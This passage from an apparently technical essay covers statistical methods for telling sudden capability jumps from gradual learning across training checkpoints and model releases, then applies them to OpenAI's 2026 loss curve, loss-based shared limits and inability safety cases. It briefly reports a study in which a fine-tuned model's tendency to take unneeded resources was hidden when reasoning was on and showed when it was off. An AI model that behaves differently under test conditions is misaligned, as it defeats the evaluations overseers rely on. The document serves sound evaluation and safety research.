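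Setting an upper limit for each of the 18 intervals, with 95% confidence that all the limits hold, requires the joint margin of about 9 points, which is 2.77 standard errors instead of 1.645. Even if the measured rise in an interval is exactly zero, establishing a joint limit of 5 points takes about 1,500 questions, not 500. The claim "no rise above D" is weaker because it sets one limit for the whole run, and its margin is only about 5 points.

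However, even if the true score is flat, the largest of 18 measured rises will typically be nearly two standard errors above zero by chance, and the single claim fails if any one interval fails. This is why the last row of the table lists about 3,000 questions. A study planned around the margin alone would probably fail to support its claim even if the claim were true.

Asking the same questions each time helps because some questions are easy for both checkpoints and others are hard for both. Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, gives the standard error of the difference between two models, or here two checkpoints, A and B:

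SE(A − B) = √(SE(A)² + SE(B)² − 2 × SE(A) × SE(B) × correlation)

The correlation is between the two sets of per-question scores. If the standard errors are equal and the correlation is 0.5, the variance of the difference is half of what it would be with different questions. Wang (2025), in *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals*, compared more than 100,000 pairs of models and found that halving is a good rule of thumb for many tests.

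Neighbouring checkpoints of one run may be more alike than two separate models, which is easy to check by counting the questions that switch between right and wrong. If a share c of the n questions switches and the net change in accuracy is small, the standard error of that change is about √(c/n). Wang's rule corresponds to a c of 25% at this accuracy. If only 10% of 500 answers switch, the standard error is 1.4 points.

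Averaging several answers to each question can reduce the noise further if the model answers with some randomness. Wang plots accuracy during training for two models that started from the same checkpoint, using a test of 500 programming tasks. The difference between them was 1.7 standard errors with one answer per task, and 3.5 after averaging each task's results over five consecutive checkpoints. That works for comparing two models, but it would blur a jump, which averaging repeated answers from a single checkpoint avoids. Miller calculates that if the model's chance of answering correctly is spread evenly from 0 to 1 across questions, four answers per question halve the variance. On multiple-choice questions, using the probability of the right answer as the score removes this source of noise, which cuts the variance by two-thirds in the same example.

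Related questions widen the margin of error. In a reading test with several questions on each passage, Miller found a standard error about three times as large as the usual formula gives. A test like that would need about nine times as many questions to reach the margin that formula gives, preferably on new passages.

### How many checkpoints it takes

Adding test questions can't make up for missing checkpoints. If accuracy rises by 40 points in a transition one doubling wide, and checkpoints are saved at each doubling, 32 of those points can fall between two consecutive checkpoints. Even with perfect measurement, the upper limit on the rise in that interval would be 32 points, so the checkpoints couldn't support a claim of "no rise above 10 points" even though the learning was smooth.

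According to the tanh formula for logistic curves, keeping every interval's share of such a transition under 10% requires about 11 checkpoints per doubling of the step count, each about 6.5% later than the last. The largest rise in the example would then be 4 points, leaving 6 for the margin if the limit is 10. A run as long as Pythia's would need about 160 checkpoints at this spacing. Pythia has 154, but they are this close together only from step 16,000 onwards.

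### Halving the spacing

Adding checkpoints divides a gradual rise in a score into smaller parts, but a jump stays within one interval however many checkpoints there are. To tell the two apart, we can measure the largest rise in any one interval, then halve the spacing and measure it again. The table gives the largest share of a logistic rise that one interval can contain.

| Spacing, in doublings | Width of 1 doubling | Width of 0.5 doublings | Width of 0.1 doublings | Single step |
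|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 80% | 98% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 1/2 | 50% | 80% | over 99.9% | 100% |
| 1/4 | 27% | 50% | 99% | 100% |
| 1/8 | 14% | 27% | 88% | 100% |

When the checkpoint spacing is well below the transition width, the curve is nearly straight between adjacent checkpoints, so halving the spacing almost halves the largest rise. This pattern is good evidence of gradual learning. If the largest rise stays near 100% as the spacing shrinks, the transition is narrower than the finest spacing, but it could still be gradual. For example, when checkpoints are a quarter of a doubling apart, a transition a tenth of a doubling wide looks like a single step.

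The decline is less regular in practice because it depends on where the checkpoints fall. Suppose a transition is one doubling wide and its midpoint is halfway between two checkpoints. Adding a checkpoint at the midpoint cuts the largest rise from 80% to 40%, and halving the spacing again cuts it to 25%. Researchers with many saved checkpoints can also run the test in reverse, by deleting every second one and measuring how much the largest rise grows.

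Financial researchers use a similar test to check whether share prices jump. *Testing for jumps in a discretely observed process* (Aït-Sahalia and Jacod, 2009) assumes that prices follow a random path plus possible jumps. The test raises every price change to the fourth power and sums the results, first at the finest spacing and then at twice that spacing. The test statistic is the second sum divided by the first.

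Raising each change to the fourth power makes large changes dominate the sum. A jump is about the same size at both spacings, so if there are jumps, the ratio of the sum at the doubled spacing to the sum at the original spacing tends to 1. In a random path without jumps, doubling the spacing makes a typical change √2 times as large, so its fourth power is four times as large. There are half as many changes, so the ratio tends to 2.

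These two values don't carry over to training scores. On a smooth curve, doubling the interval doubles each change and makes its fourth power 16 times as large, so with half as many changes the ratio would be 8. If the scores were only independent noise, the changes would be equally large at both spacings and the ratio would be about ½. Noise therefore lowers the ratio and could make smooth learning look like a jump. The method also assumes many almost exact observations. Aït-Sahalia and Jacod applied it to every transaction in Dow Jones stocks in 2005, whereas a training run may have 20 noisy checkpoints. For training runs, it is safer to compare the largest rises directly, and to simulate smooth learning on the same schedule to see how much noise adds to those rises.

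Aït-Sahalia and Jacod also note that a price path without jumps doesn't prove that the process behind it can't produce them. Similarly, smooth learning in one training run doesn't show that a run with another seed would also learn smoothly.

### Retraining from a saved checkpoint

When no one saved a checkpoint inside an important interval, researchers can resume training from the checkpoint before it and save or test the model much more often. Pythia's gap between steps 512 and 1,000 is 488 steps, or 0.3% of the run. Testing every ten steps would give about 49 new measurements, with the step count rising by at most 2% from one to the next. Each interval would then cover at most about 3% of a transition that spans one doubling of the step count.

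If the score never falls, an interval whose upper limit is below D can't contain a rise above D, so it doesn't have to be retrained. When the claim covers a longer span, the same applies to each pair of neighbouring intervals. In most runs, only the few parts around the main rise will fail the equivalence test and need retraining.

A continued run has to start with the same weights, learning rate and optimizer state (which includes running averages of recent updates) as the original, and train on the same data in the same order. *K2-Horizon* (2026) describes a large open run whose developers saved a checkpoint every 250 steps and sometimes resumed from an earlier one. At the start of the second phase, they kept only the weights, discarded the optimizer state, and raised the learning rate from near zero over 1,000 steps. A 488-step rerun of Pythia started this way would never reach the full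 learning rate, so it couldn't show how fast the original model learned.

Even a careful rerun may not follow exactly the same path. Xin (2026), in *MoE Pretraining*, studied small mixture-of-experts models, in which a router sends each token to a few of many subnetworks. Xin resumed one training run from two points, either changing one weight by the smallest possible amount or dividing the work differently between processors. Resuming at 10% of the run led to a substantially different final model, while resuming at 84% led to almost the same one. In Xin's other runs, changes this small didn't shift the final loss by more than the normal variation between seeds.

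Ordinary models, which send every token through the same weights, were much more stable. In high-precision arithmetic, runs with and without a comparable change at the start of training ended with predictions 12% as far apart as those of two different seeds. In lower precision, the figure was 58%. Pythia models are ordinary in this sense, but step 512 is less than 1% of the way through their training, so a rerun could still drift from the original.

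For this reason, it is best to treat a rerun as a new run that shares its first 512 steps with the old one. Its score at step 1,000 should be close to the public checkpoint's. If it is, and several reruns all show the rise spread over hundreds of steps, it is hard to argue that the original jumped. The step at which learning was fastest may still differ between runs.

The Allen Institute for AI (Ai2) did something similar with the one-billion-weight OLMo 2. According to the *OLMo 2 0425 1B early training* model card, Ai2 restarted the model from the original step 0 and saved a checkpoint every 1,000 steps for 37,000 steps. The rerun isn't identical to the original, according to the card, which lists checkpoints at steps 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 from both runs so that users can compare them. Checkpoints 1,000 steps apart are still too widely spaced to study changes in the first thousand steps.

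For small models, a new training run may be practical. *Language Models Grow Less Humanlike beyond Phase Transition* trained several GPT-2 models on 10 billion tokens each, and each run took about 70 hours on a single GPU. Its checkpoints include one at 1.5 billion tokens, which falls inside the gap in Pythia's schedule, but one extra point would reveal little about a fast change.

### Planting jumps to check the method

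A finding of no jump is more convincing if the same analysis detects jumps added on purpose. The simplest way to add one is to pick a random checkpoint and change enough of the recorded answers from wrong to right, there and at every later checkpoint, to raise accuracy by D. If, in more than about 5% of such trials, the complete analysis still concludes that there was no rise above D, its upper limits on the size of a jump are too low.

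This also catches software problems. For example, a change-point search with the default settings of the ruptures package would misplace or miss most planted jumps.

Altering answers tests the statistics, but not whether the questions measure the ability. Testing the questions requires changing the model itself. Kaplan (2026) did this in *A Calibrated Instrument for Detecting Disposition Drift in Language Models* to test a method for detecting when a model becomes less well behaved. Kaplan trained copies of two small models on 6,000 medical questions, a chosen share of which had subtly harmful answers. The main test used 180 prompts to check whether a model would turn down resources or powers that its task didn't require.

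Kaplan also measured every model twice to see how much the results differ when the model hasn't changed. On the main test, the 95% interval for that difference excluded zero for 2 of 40 models, the number expected by chance.

One of the models, Qwen3.5-9B, can reason before it answers. With reasoning on, a copy trained on 75% harmful answers behaved almost the same as one trained only on correct answers. The difference was −1.2 points (95% interval −3.2 to +1.4), which would pass an equivalence test with a limit of 5 points. With reasoning off, the same weights scored 30 points lower than the comparison model.

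An equivalence test bounds only the change in the score under the test's conditions. A series of checkpoints could pass even if the underlying ability jumped, because the prompts or settings might hide the jump. To check for this, researchers could train a copy of a checkpoint on the skill, substitute it for the original, and see whether the score changes. They should repeat this under each setting that users might choose.

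### When none of n abilities jumped

If researchers test n abilities and none jumps, they can estimate an upper limit on the chance that an untested ability will jump. If a share q of all abilities jump, the chance of seeing no jumps in the sample is (1 − q)ⁿ. Setting this to 5% gives q ≈ 3/n, so at 95% confidence, at most about 3/n of abilities jump.

| Abilities tested, none of which jumped | Upper limit on the share that jump |
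|---|---|
| 30 | 10% |
| 60 | 5% |
| 300 | 1% |

The 3/n limit assumes that the method finds every jump. If planted jumps show that it finds only a fraction s of real ones, the limit becomes 3/(n × s). With 60 abilities and a method that finds 80% of jumps, the limit rises from 5% to about 6%. The same rule applies to the method's miss rate, so a method that finds all 60 planted jumps misses at most about 5% of jumps like those.

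Even if only a small share of abilities jump, the chance that at least one untested ability jumps can be high. For example, if 5% of abilities jump, and jumps are independent, the chance that at least one of 20 untested abilities that matter will jump is 64%.

The calculation's greatest weakness is its assumption that the tested abilities are a random sample of those that matter. Researchers tend to test abilities for which good questions exist and on which current models score above zero. Dangerous abilities may require many consecutive correct steps, which would make them more likely to rise suddenly. The tested abilities may also be closely related. Sixty kinds of grammar question put to one model are not independent, and if they amount to only ten independent cases, the limit is about 26%.

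### Ranking the evidence

The table ranks these kinds of evidence from strongest to weakest, for a claim about one score in one training set-up.

| Evidence | What it can support | Main cost |
|---|---|---|
| Retraining with dense checkpoints, several times | The rise was gradual down to the new spacing, in every rerun | Training for the intervals in question |
| Halving the spacing with saved checkpoints | The rise was gradual down to the finest saved spacing | Testing more checkpoints |
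| Equivalence test on sparse checkpoints | No rise above D, if the score never fell between checkpoints | Hundreds or thousands of test questions |
| No jumps among n other abilities | At most about 3/n of similar abilities jump | Testing many abilities |
| Non-significant change-point test | Very little | Almost nothing |

The table has no row for planted jumps because they aren't evidence of how the model learned, but a check with planted jumps strengthens any of the evidence listed there. It usually makes sense to start with the equivalence test because it shows which intervals are worth retraining.

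## Trend breaks between successive models

Developers release new models every few months, and researchers plot their scores against release dates to see whether progress has sped up. Each released model acts as a checkpoint, with nothing public in between. Such a series is harder to interpret than a training run because it often has only a dozen or two points at uneven dates, and successive models differ in size, data, training method and training time. It also has no repeat runs, because developers don't retrain their largest models with different seeds.

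### Counting only the best models

Many trend lines include only models that beat every earlier one on release. This selection alone can produce an acceleration. Suppose laboratory A's best model scores 120 and gains 6 points a year, while laboratory B's scores 110 and gains 12. B overtakes A after 20 months, and from then on the record rises twice as fast, although neither laboratory has sped up. If every laboratory improves along a straight line, any bend in the record's trend line will be upwards.

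Chance has a similar effect. If five equally good models have scores with random errors of about 2 points, the best score will be 2.3 points too high on average, and with twenty models, 3.7 points too high. Progress therefore tends to look faster in periods with more releases.

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, checked for such effects in *Have AI Capabilities Accelerated?* (2026) by repeating its analysis on four versions of the data. One contains only record-setting models, and another contains the main numbered releases from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind. The other two give the record for every day, with one holding it flat between record-setting releases and the other joining those releases with straight lines. Epoch AI reached the same broad conclusions with all four.

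### A jump in level or a change in slope

A trend can break in two ways, which this formula separates:

y(t) = a + bt + c × [t ≥ τ] + g × max(0, t − τ)

Here τ is the date of the break, and the square bracket is 1 from that date on and 0 before it. The constant c is a jump in level, and g is a change in slope.

A jump in a score and a change in its slope can look alike at first. Suppose the score has been rising by 6 points a year. After one year, a jump of 8 points with no change in slope gives a total gain of 14 points, and so does a new slope of 14 points a year with no jump. After three years, the gains are 26 and 42 points. Someone with one year of data after the break could easily mistake one for the other and make a very different forecast.

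The forum post *Thoughts on extrapolating time horizons* argues this way about reinforcement learning on problems with checkable answers. Developers were rapidly increasing this training until it used almost as much compute as pretraining. If the resulting acceleration stopped soon, it would have moved the long-term trend forward once, by less than a year, without making it permanently steeper.

Many piecewise fits force the two lines to meet at the break, which sets c, the size of the jump, to zero. If the score did jump, such a fit shows the jump as a change in slope and may also put the break at the wrong date.

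### Eight curves on four measures

Epoch AI compared eight curves on each of four measures:

- the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), which combines many benchmarks into one score
- the logarithm of the time horizon published by METR, an independent organisation that evaluates AI models. The time horizon is the length of task, in human working time, at which a model succeeds half the time.
- an index built from several mathematics benchmarks
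- an index built from WeirdML V2, a benchmark of unusual machine-learning problems

The mathematics index shows how such scores work. Each model i has an ability θᵢ, and its probability of answering question j correctly is

1/(1 + exp(−aⱼ(θᵢ − bⱼ)))

where bⱼ is the question's difficulty and aⱼ sets how sharply it separates weak models from strong ones. Equal steps on this scale are equal changes in log-odds, and as with scores during training, another scale could remove a bend or create one.

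| Curve | Formula | Speed of progress |
|---|---|---|
| Straight line | a + bt | Constant |
| Reasoning split | One line for reasoning models, another for the rest | Constant within each group |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a break that the data choose | Changes at most once |
| Log-augmented | a + t(b + c ln t) | Rises, but more and more slowly |
| Quadratic | a + bt + ct² | Rises steadily |
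| Power law | a + b(t + t₀)ᵖ, with p above 1 | Rises |
| Exponential | a + b exp(ct) | Rises by a constant percentage |
| Hyperbolic | a + b/(t₀ − t) | Becomes infinite at date t₀ |

Epoch AI judged the curves by how well they predicted later models. It fitted each curve to the earliest data, measured the error on what came afterwards, then added one more observation and repeated. The main criterion, chosen in advance, was the error over the next six months. This guards against choosing a flexible curve that fits old data but forecasts badly. Epoch AI also checked whether dropping single observations, or blocks of daily data, would change which curve ranked best, and calls this check approximate.

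On the first three measures, progress was clearly faster than a single straight line from 2023 onwards. The reasoning split did best overall. It combines both kinds of break, a one-off jump for reasoning models and a slope two to three times as steep.

However, several smoothly accelerating curves also did well on each measure. Five of the eight candidate curves speed up without a break, so the analysis supports acceleration much better than it supports a sudden change. The three measures mostly cover programming and mathematics, where developers can check answers automatically and have trained most heavily, so progress in other areas may not have sped up as much.

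A single straight line predicted best on WeirdML. The benchmark gives models only five attempts at each problem and no outside tools, and Epoch AI suggests that recent training hasn't targeted such conditions. But WeirdML has only about a year of data from before reasoning models, which makes a break hard to detect. If models arrive at a constant rate, the standard error of a slope is roughly proportional to T^(−3/2), where T is the length of the record. One year of data therefore gives a standard error nearly three times as large as two years would. Finding no break here is weak evidence that there was none, and the same is true of a non-significant change-point test on a training run.

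### When did the 2024 break happen?

A reasoning model writes out a long chain of reasoning before it answers. OpenAI released the first two, o1-preview and o1-mini, in September 2024. The reasoning split sorts models by how they work rather than when they came out, so it has no break date, and a non-reasoning model released in 2025 stays on the old trend line. The grouping therefore builds in a hypothesis about the cause. A good fit shows that something about these models matters, but it can't show which part, because developers also began using more reinforcement learning and more computing power per answer within the same few months. Epoch AI says the split is not perfectly clean.

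Fits that estimate the break date from the data give different dates. Epoch AI's *AI capabilities progress has sped up* dates a 90% acceleration in the ECI to April 2024, five months before the first reasoning models, and a 40% acceleration in METR's time horizon to October 2024. When Epoch AI split the ECI by type of model, the slopes were 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for the others, a ratio of 2.3, compared with 1.9 for the April 2024 break.

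The forum post *I'm confused by the change in the METR trend* tested how firmly the time-horizon data fix the date. Its writer fitted one line and then two to the logarithm of the record horizons, and the two lines had the better BIC. A commenter with experience of piecewise regression predicted that the position of the break would be unstable. The writer then removed a random 20% of the models a few thousand times and recorded the break date each time:

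| Percentile | Break date | Approximate calendar date |
|---|---|---|
| 5th | 2023.00 | start of January 2023 |
| 25th | 2024.14 | late February 2024 |
| 50th | 2024.31 | late April 2024 |
| 75th | 2024.35 | early May 2024 |
| 95th | 2024.36 | mid-May 2024 |

The dates spread over more than a year on the early side but hardly at all on the late side. Removing a fifth of the data measures only how much the result depends on particular models. Even for a simple average, it gives a spread about half the true standard error. Epoch AI's date for the same measure, October 2024, is about five months later than the 95th percentile, so the narrow upper end, which would rule out September 2024, can't be a reliable limit.

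The writer at first thought the early date counted against the reasoning explanation, because several models on the faster trend didn't use long chains of reasoning. Separate lines for the two types of model later persuaded the writer that reasoning was responsible, although an increase in reinforcement learning could have started at the same time. One commenter pointed out that Anthropic's Claude 3.5 Sonnet kept pace with o1 on software tasks without long chains of reasoning. If reinforcement learning was the main cause, splitting models by visible reasoning puts some of them in the wrong group.

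The time-horizon scale may also change the slope of the trend. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) re-estimated the scale from 228 tasks and 26 models, and found that between about 2 and 30 minutes, longer tasks are hardly any harder for AI. Raising a model's time horizon from 3 to 30 minutes therefore takes a much smaller gain in ability than raising it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. If a model series improved steadily in ability, its time horizon on METR's chart would start rising faster as it entered this range and slow down as it left.

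Slopes are otherwise more robust than levels. ErnestScribbler (2026), *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, allowed for uncertainty in how long people take on tasks and found that doubling times changed by less than 10% in every variation. Counting failed human attempts raised the horizons by 28–47%. An error that multiplies every horizon by the same factor shifts the trend line without changing its slope. An error that grows with task length would change the slope, and ErnestScribbler couldn't test for one such error: more skilled people attempting the harder tasks.

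The same chart has even led to opposite conclusions about whether growth is speeding up or slowing. Ge, Bastani and Bastani (2026), in *Are AI Capabilities Increasing Exponentially?*, fitted an S-curve to METR's data and found that its steepest point had already passed, which would mean that growth was slowing. Epoch AI's comparison two months later found acceleration, and METR's November update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly…* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026), still describes rapid improvement. An S-curve fitted before a series has levelled off depends heavily on the estimated ceiling.

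### Laboratories that sped up at different times

The trend in record scores across all laboratories can also combine breaks from different laboratories. In *nostalgebraist's Shortform*, the blogger nostalgebraist argues that the 2024 acceleration was specific to OpenAI. Its models roughly doubled their rate of improvement on the ECI and then held most of the records, so the overall trend followed theirs. Anthropic's models show no such break until late 2025, when their rate roughly doubled. Anthropic then took the lead.

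This matters for the second break. According to EconoTimes' *METR Finds Anthropic Benchmark Progress Accelerated 1.9-Fold Since October 2025* (2026), METR thinks AI assistance with research probably caused much of the acceleration, but found no decisive evidence. nostalgebraist asks why the acceleration couldn't be the same gain from reinforcement learning that OpenAI had made a year earlier. If the whole industry had doubled its speed twice, it would now be moving four times as fast as before 2024, a much larger increase than if two laboratories had each doubled their speed once.

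The argument explains the pattern with one cause instead of two. But both series are short and noisy, and similar slopes don't establish a shared cause. Internal records of how much reinforcement learning each Anthropic model received would be more informative than another fit.

The Anthropic break may include a jump as well as a change in slope. In *dprkay's Shortform*, dprkay (2026) redrew METR's chart by model family. The points also fit quite well with a jump when Anthropic moved from its Opus models to the larger Mythos, followed by a slope 1.63 times the old one. METR had argued against a jump alone, not a jump combined with a change in slope. If both are allowed, the data require a smaller change in slope.

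### The fall in OpenAI's pretraining loss

*Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026), published in November 2026 by OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, reports a different kind of series. It gives the loss of OpenAI's base models on a fixed set of text from OpenAI's own code, measured after pretraining and before reinforcement learning. OpenAI calls this loss, averaged over all tokens, log-perplexity.

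Cotra, Denain and Cunningham (2026), in *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss*, fitted two straight lines to METR's plot of 13 of these models. Loss fell by 0.022 nats a year until a break in February 2026 and by 0.156 afterwards, 7.1 times as fast. They left OpenAI's newest internal model out of the fit. In a later update, METR gave a range of about four to ten times, depending on how one fits the trend, according to Techkoll's *METR föreslår förklaring till glappet mellan Open AI:s perplexitet och kapacitetsmåtten* (2026).

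The range is wide partly because the first line's slope is so close to zero. GPT-3.5 had a loss of about 0.99 and GPT-4 about 0.91, according to overfeed.news' *OpenAI publishes Perplexity and Intelligence post* (2026). That drop of 0.08 is about as large as the total fall the first line predicts from 2022 to February 2026. Don't Worry About the Vase's *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence* (2026) reports little change from GPT-4 to GPT-5.2, almost three years later. The "slow" period was therefore mostly one early drop and a plateau. Leaving out GPT-3.5 would bring the first line's slope nearer to zero and make the ratio much larger, even though the 2026 data would be the same.

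#### Possible measurement problems

Don't Worry About the Vase suggests that OpenAI changed how its models split text into tokens between GPT-4 and GPT-4o, and may not have corrected for it. If the new tokens were 3% longer on this code, a model that predicted the text equally well would have a loss per token about 0.027 higher, enough to hide more than a year of progress at the old rate. That could make the plateau look flatter, but wouldn't explain the fall in 2026. The blog also reports that Toby Ord, a philosopher who writes on AI risk, worries that the curve's shape is an artefact of measurement. OpenAI acknowledges that the test set is small. The blog's author doubts that this explains the shape, and repeating the measurement on a second, larger set would help settle the matter.

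Changes in training data are harder to rule out. Patel and Han trained small models on public data and methods from each year between 2019 and 2025. *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026) reports that better data made training 12 times as efficient, while better models made it 3.7 times as efficient. They compared their models on benchmarks because loss on a fixed text doesn't fairly compare models trained on different data. If OpenAI's newer training data contain more code like OpenAI's own, loss on the test set could fall faster than general ability improves.

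#### Delayed gains arriving together

In a forum reply in *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) offers a less dramatic explanation of the break. According to gw, OpenAI had tried and failed for two years to scale up pretraining. Around March 2026 it finished a model, nicknamed Spud, that its president Greg Brockman described as two years of research coming to fruition at once. On this account, solving the scaling problem let OpenAI apply two years of ordinary improvements together and use computing power that had become available in the meantime. gw doesn't claim this is certain, but thinks METR should have treated it as the default explanation.

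We can roughly estimate how much this could explain from METR's slopes. The first line falls by 0.044 from February 2024 to February 2026, and the second falls by another 0.117 by November 2026. Spread evenly over the whole period, the total drop is about 0.06 a year, which is 2.7 times the old rate instead of 7 times. The remaining acceleration could be real, but failed attempts at scaling would also have lowered the old rate, making it a poor baseline.

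If OpenAI was catching up, the curve should flatten once the delayed gains run out, but if the acceleration is lasting, the curve should stay steep. OpenAI's internal model has a lower loss than its latest release, so the curve isn't flattening yet, but nine months is too short to tell. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, would like to see the same plot against training compute. If compute rose little for two years and then jumped, a trend that is straight against compute could bend sharply against dates.

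#### No matching break in ability

According to Techkoll, METR found no break in early 2026 in either the ECI or its own capability index. In a research note of 5 December, METR's Megan Kinniment, Manish Shetty and Brian Goodrich offer a hypothesis for why. Models differ in how well they use long outputs, such as chains of reasoning, and getting better at this can raise benchmark scores with little change in loss. If those gains slowed while gains from pretraining sped up, the two together could have kept the indices rising in a straight line.

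Conversely, in 2024 the capability measures accelerated while OpenAI's loss stayed almost flat. A report of a trend break therefore needs to name the measure, just as a report of a jump in training does.

### Shared limits based on loss

Pachocki argues that developers should use loss to compare their models and set shared safety standards. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, describes the proposal in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (2026). Each laboratory would adopt "common limits" based on loss and other measurements, and wouldn't cross a limit until its ability to understand and monitor AI behaviour had reached a particular milestone.

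The argument for such limits depends partly on linking abilities to levels of loss. According to overfeed.news, OpenAI reports that a model with a loss of about 0.76 began to produce groundbreaking results in mathematics, and the company expects further transformative abilities at 0.68 to 0.70.

| Loss, in nats | Typical probability of the right token | What OpenAI connects with it |
|---|---|---|
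| 0.99 | 37% | GPT-3.5 |
| 0.91 | 40% | GPT-4 |
| 0.76 | 47% | Groundbreaking mathematics |
| 0.68–0.70 | 50–51% | Further transformative abilities, expected |

The "typical" probability here is exp(−loss), a geometric average over tokens. The changes look small, but they apply to every token.

How soon a model reaches the next level depends on which slope continues. Falling from 0.76 to 0.68–0.70 takes about five or six months at 0.156 a year, 12 to 16 months at 0.06 a year, and about three years at the old rate of 0.022 a year.

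In reply, Jared Kaplan published Anthropic's own loss curve. He agrees that loss is an excellent research tool for forecasting a model's strength after pretraining, but sees drawbacks in using it as a limit, mainly that it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. Techkoll quotes his finding that large-scale reinforcement learning greatly improved models' abilities with almost no change in loss. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, gives the example of GPT-4o and o3, which had roughly equal pretraining losses but ECI capability scores of 127 and 149. At the ECI's rate of 14 points a year for reasoning models, the 22-point gap is about a year and a half of progress.

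Lorica also reports two of Anthropic's practical objections to a limit on pretraining. It would encourage laboratories to get more out of reinforcement learning, which has its own alignment problems, and they could use the waiting time to find better training methods.

Outside evidence suggests that the effect is large but not total. Ivanov (2026), in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%…*, studied reasoning models with public weights. At a fixed loss, their ECI scores rose 52% as fast as the record score for such models (95% interval 35–75%). The result was similar for loss measured on code, web text or other data. If it carried over to the leading laboratories, a cap on loss could at most halve the speed of progress. Ivanov is unsure that it would carry over, especially if a cap pushed developers to put more effort into other methods.

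Anthropic's loss curve, which runs from Claude 1 to recent internal models, doesn't settle whether 2026 brought an industry-wide trend break. Only its shape can be compared with OpenAI's, because the two companies use different data and units (Faisal, *Anthropic Publishes Claude's Loss Curve*, 2026). According to Techkoll, METR also sees faster progress in 2026 in Anthropic's curve, but less clearly than in OpenAI's. This is partly because Anthropic's loss had kept falling before 2026, while OpenAI's was fairly flat. That fits gw's account of a delay at OpenAI, but a general acceleration could produce the same difference if it affected OpenAI more.

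### Can so few models locate a threshold?

Du and colleagues had good evidence for loss thresholds because they tested many checkpoints of several models, all trained on the same data. A series of released models gives much weaker evidence. If the model at 0.76 makes mathematical discoveries and its predecessor didn't, any threshold is between their losses. But there may be no threshold, since the predecessor might have made such discoveries too rarely for anyone to notice.

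Later models in such a series also tend to have lower loss, more reinforcement learning and better tools, all at once. If an ability is absent from the first ten models and present in the last three, a cut-off in any of these quantities separates the two groups equally well. GPT-4o and o3 show that loss alone can't be the right quantity for every ability.

OpenAI's next range is 0.02 wide, which is narrow compared with the likely gaps between models. At the recent rate, it takes less than seven weeks to cross. Two models released three months apart would differ by about 0.04, so one could be above the range and the next below it. If the later model had striking new abilities, nobody could tell from the two releases whether those abilities appeared at 0.70, at 0.68 or gradually across the gap.

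The prediction is still useful because OpenAI made it before reaching that range. Don't Worry About the Vase quotes the AI risk writer Eliezer Yudkowsky saying that nobody had predicted which abilities would appear at which loss. To make its prediction a test, OpenAI would need to name the abilities, the metric and the size of improvement in advance, because "further transformative capabilities" leaves too much room to choose an example afterwards.

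Developers can also get much better evidence from checkpoints of a single pretraining run than from waiting for new releases, because loss changes only slightly between training steps. OpenAI could take checkpoints of one run at losses of 0.74, 0.73, 0.72 and so on, give each the same reinforcement learning, and test them all on the same problems. If an ability stayed absent until the loss fell to a particular level and then rose quickly, and this happened in several repeats, that would be good evidence of a threshold for that training method. A steady rise would be evidence against one. Outsiders can run this experiment only on model families with public checkpoints, and those models may be too weak to show the abilities that matter.

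## Safety cases that assume no sudden jump

In the April 2025 version of its *Preparedness Framework*, a policy on severe risks, OpenAI wrote that its models' "own limitations" had until then given it confidence that they were safe to deploy. A test supports that reasoning on the day it is run, but applying the reasoning to the following months requires assuming something about how much the model, or its successor, can improve before the next test.

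### The inability argument

A safety case built this way makes what people call an inability argument, which has two premises:

1. When the developer last tested the model, it lacked the dangerous ability. Its score y₀ was below a threshold τ, the score at which the developer would need stronger safeguards.
2. The score can't reach τ before the next test.

The second premise is a claim about the largest rise in one interval. If y(t) is the score at time t, it requires that, for every t between the two tests,

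y(t) − y₀ < τ − y₀

The right-hand side of the condition is the safety margin. Accepting the argument therefore means accepting that the score does not rise by more than this margin between tests, which requires evidence against a jump. The condition applies throughout the interval, so it also fails if the score crosses the threshold and falls back before the next test.

A safety case depends more on the assumption of no sudden jump when the model can change more between tests. A released model's score can rise only if people find better prompts, give it better tools or train it further. A model in training changes at every step, and its developer may already be using recent checkpoints internally. A successor can differ from the tested model even more.

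Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in February, makes several inability claims. Anthropic judged that Claude Opus 4.6, then its most capable model, was "far from being able to fully automate" research and development in key domains, and rated the risk from such automation as very low. METR (2026) reviewed that part of the report in May. It would probably have disagreed with the rating on the report's evidence alone, but it agreed because of evidence from after the model's release, including its own tests and the absence of public reports that the model had automated any key domain. Post-release evidence is not available when a developer is deciding whether to release a model.

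### A test after four times the training

Suppose a model scores 20% on a set of dangerous tasks, the threshold is 50%, and the next test comes after training has doubled twice. If the score follows a logistic curve from 0 to 100%, its log-odds rise linearly with the logarithm of training, by 2 ln 9 ≈ 4.39 every W doublings, where W is the transition width. The log-odds start at ln(0.2/0.8) = −1.39, and two doublings add 8.79/W.

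| Transition width, in doublings | Score at the next test |
|---|---|
| 2 | 95% |
| 6 | 52% |
| 10 | 38% |

The argument holds only if the transition is wider than about 6.3 doublings, or a factor of about 80 in training.

Few people would call a transition of six doublings a jump, so the second premise can fail without any abrupt learning. In this example, the score would rise from 20% to 59% under constant-rate learning and to 80% under a straight-line rise. This safety case therefore has to show that the ability grows slowly as well as smoothly.

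For an interval of k doublings, the width has to satisfy

W > 4.39k / [ln(τ/(1 − τ)) − ln(y₀/(1 − y₀))]

The table applies this to a threshold of 50%. Each entry is the narrowest transition, in doublings, for which the argument still works.

| Score at the last test | Next test at 4 times the training | At 2 times | At 1.4 times |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 1.9 | 1.0 | 0.5 |
| 5% | 3.0 | 1.5 | 0.7 |
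| 10% | 4.0 | 2.0 | 1.0 |
| 20% | 6.3 | 3.2 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 10.4 | 5.2 | 2.6 |
| 40% | 21.7 | 10.8 | 5.4 |

Copying in Pythia went from absent to nearly complete in less than one doubling of training. If a dangerous ability developed as quickly and evaluations were run only after each fourfold increase in training, the ability could score 1% at one evaluation and be nearly complete before the next.

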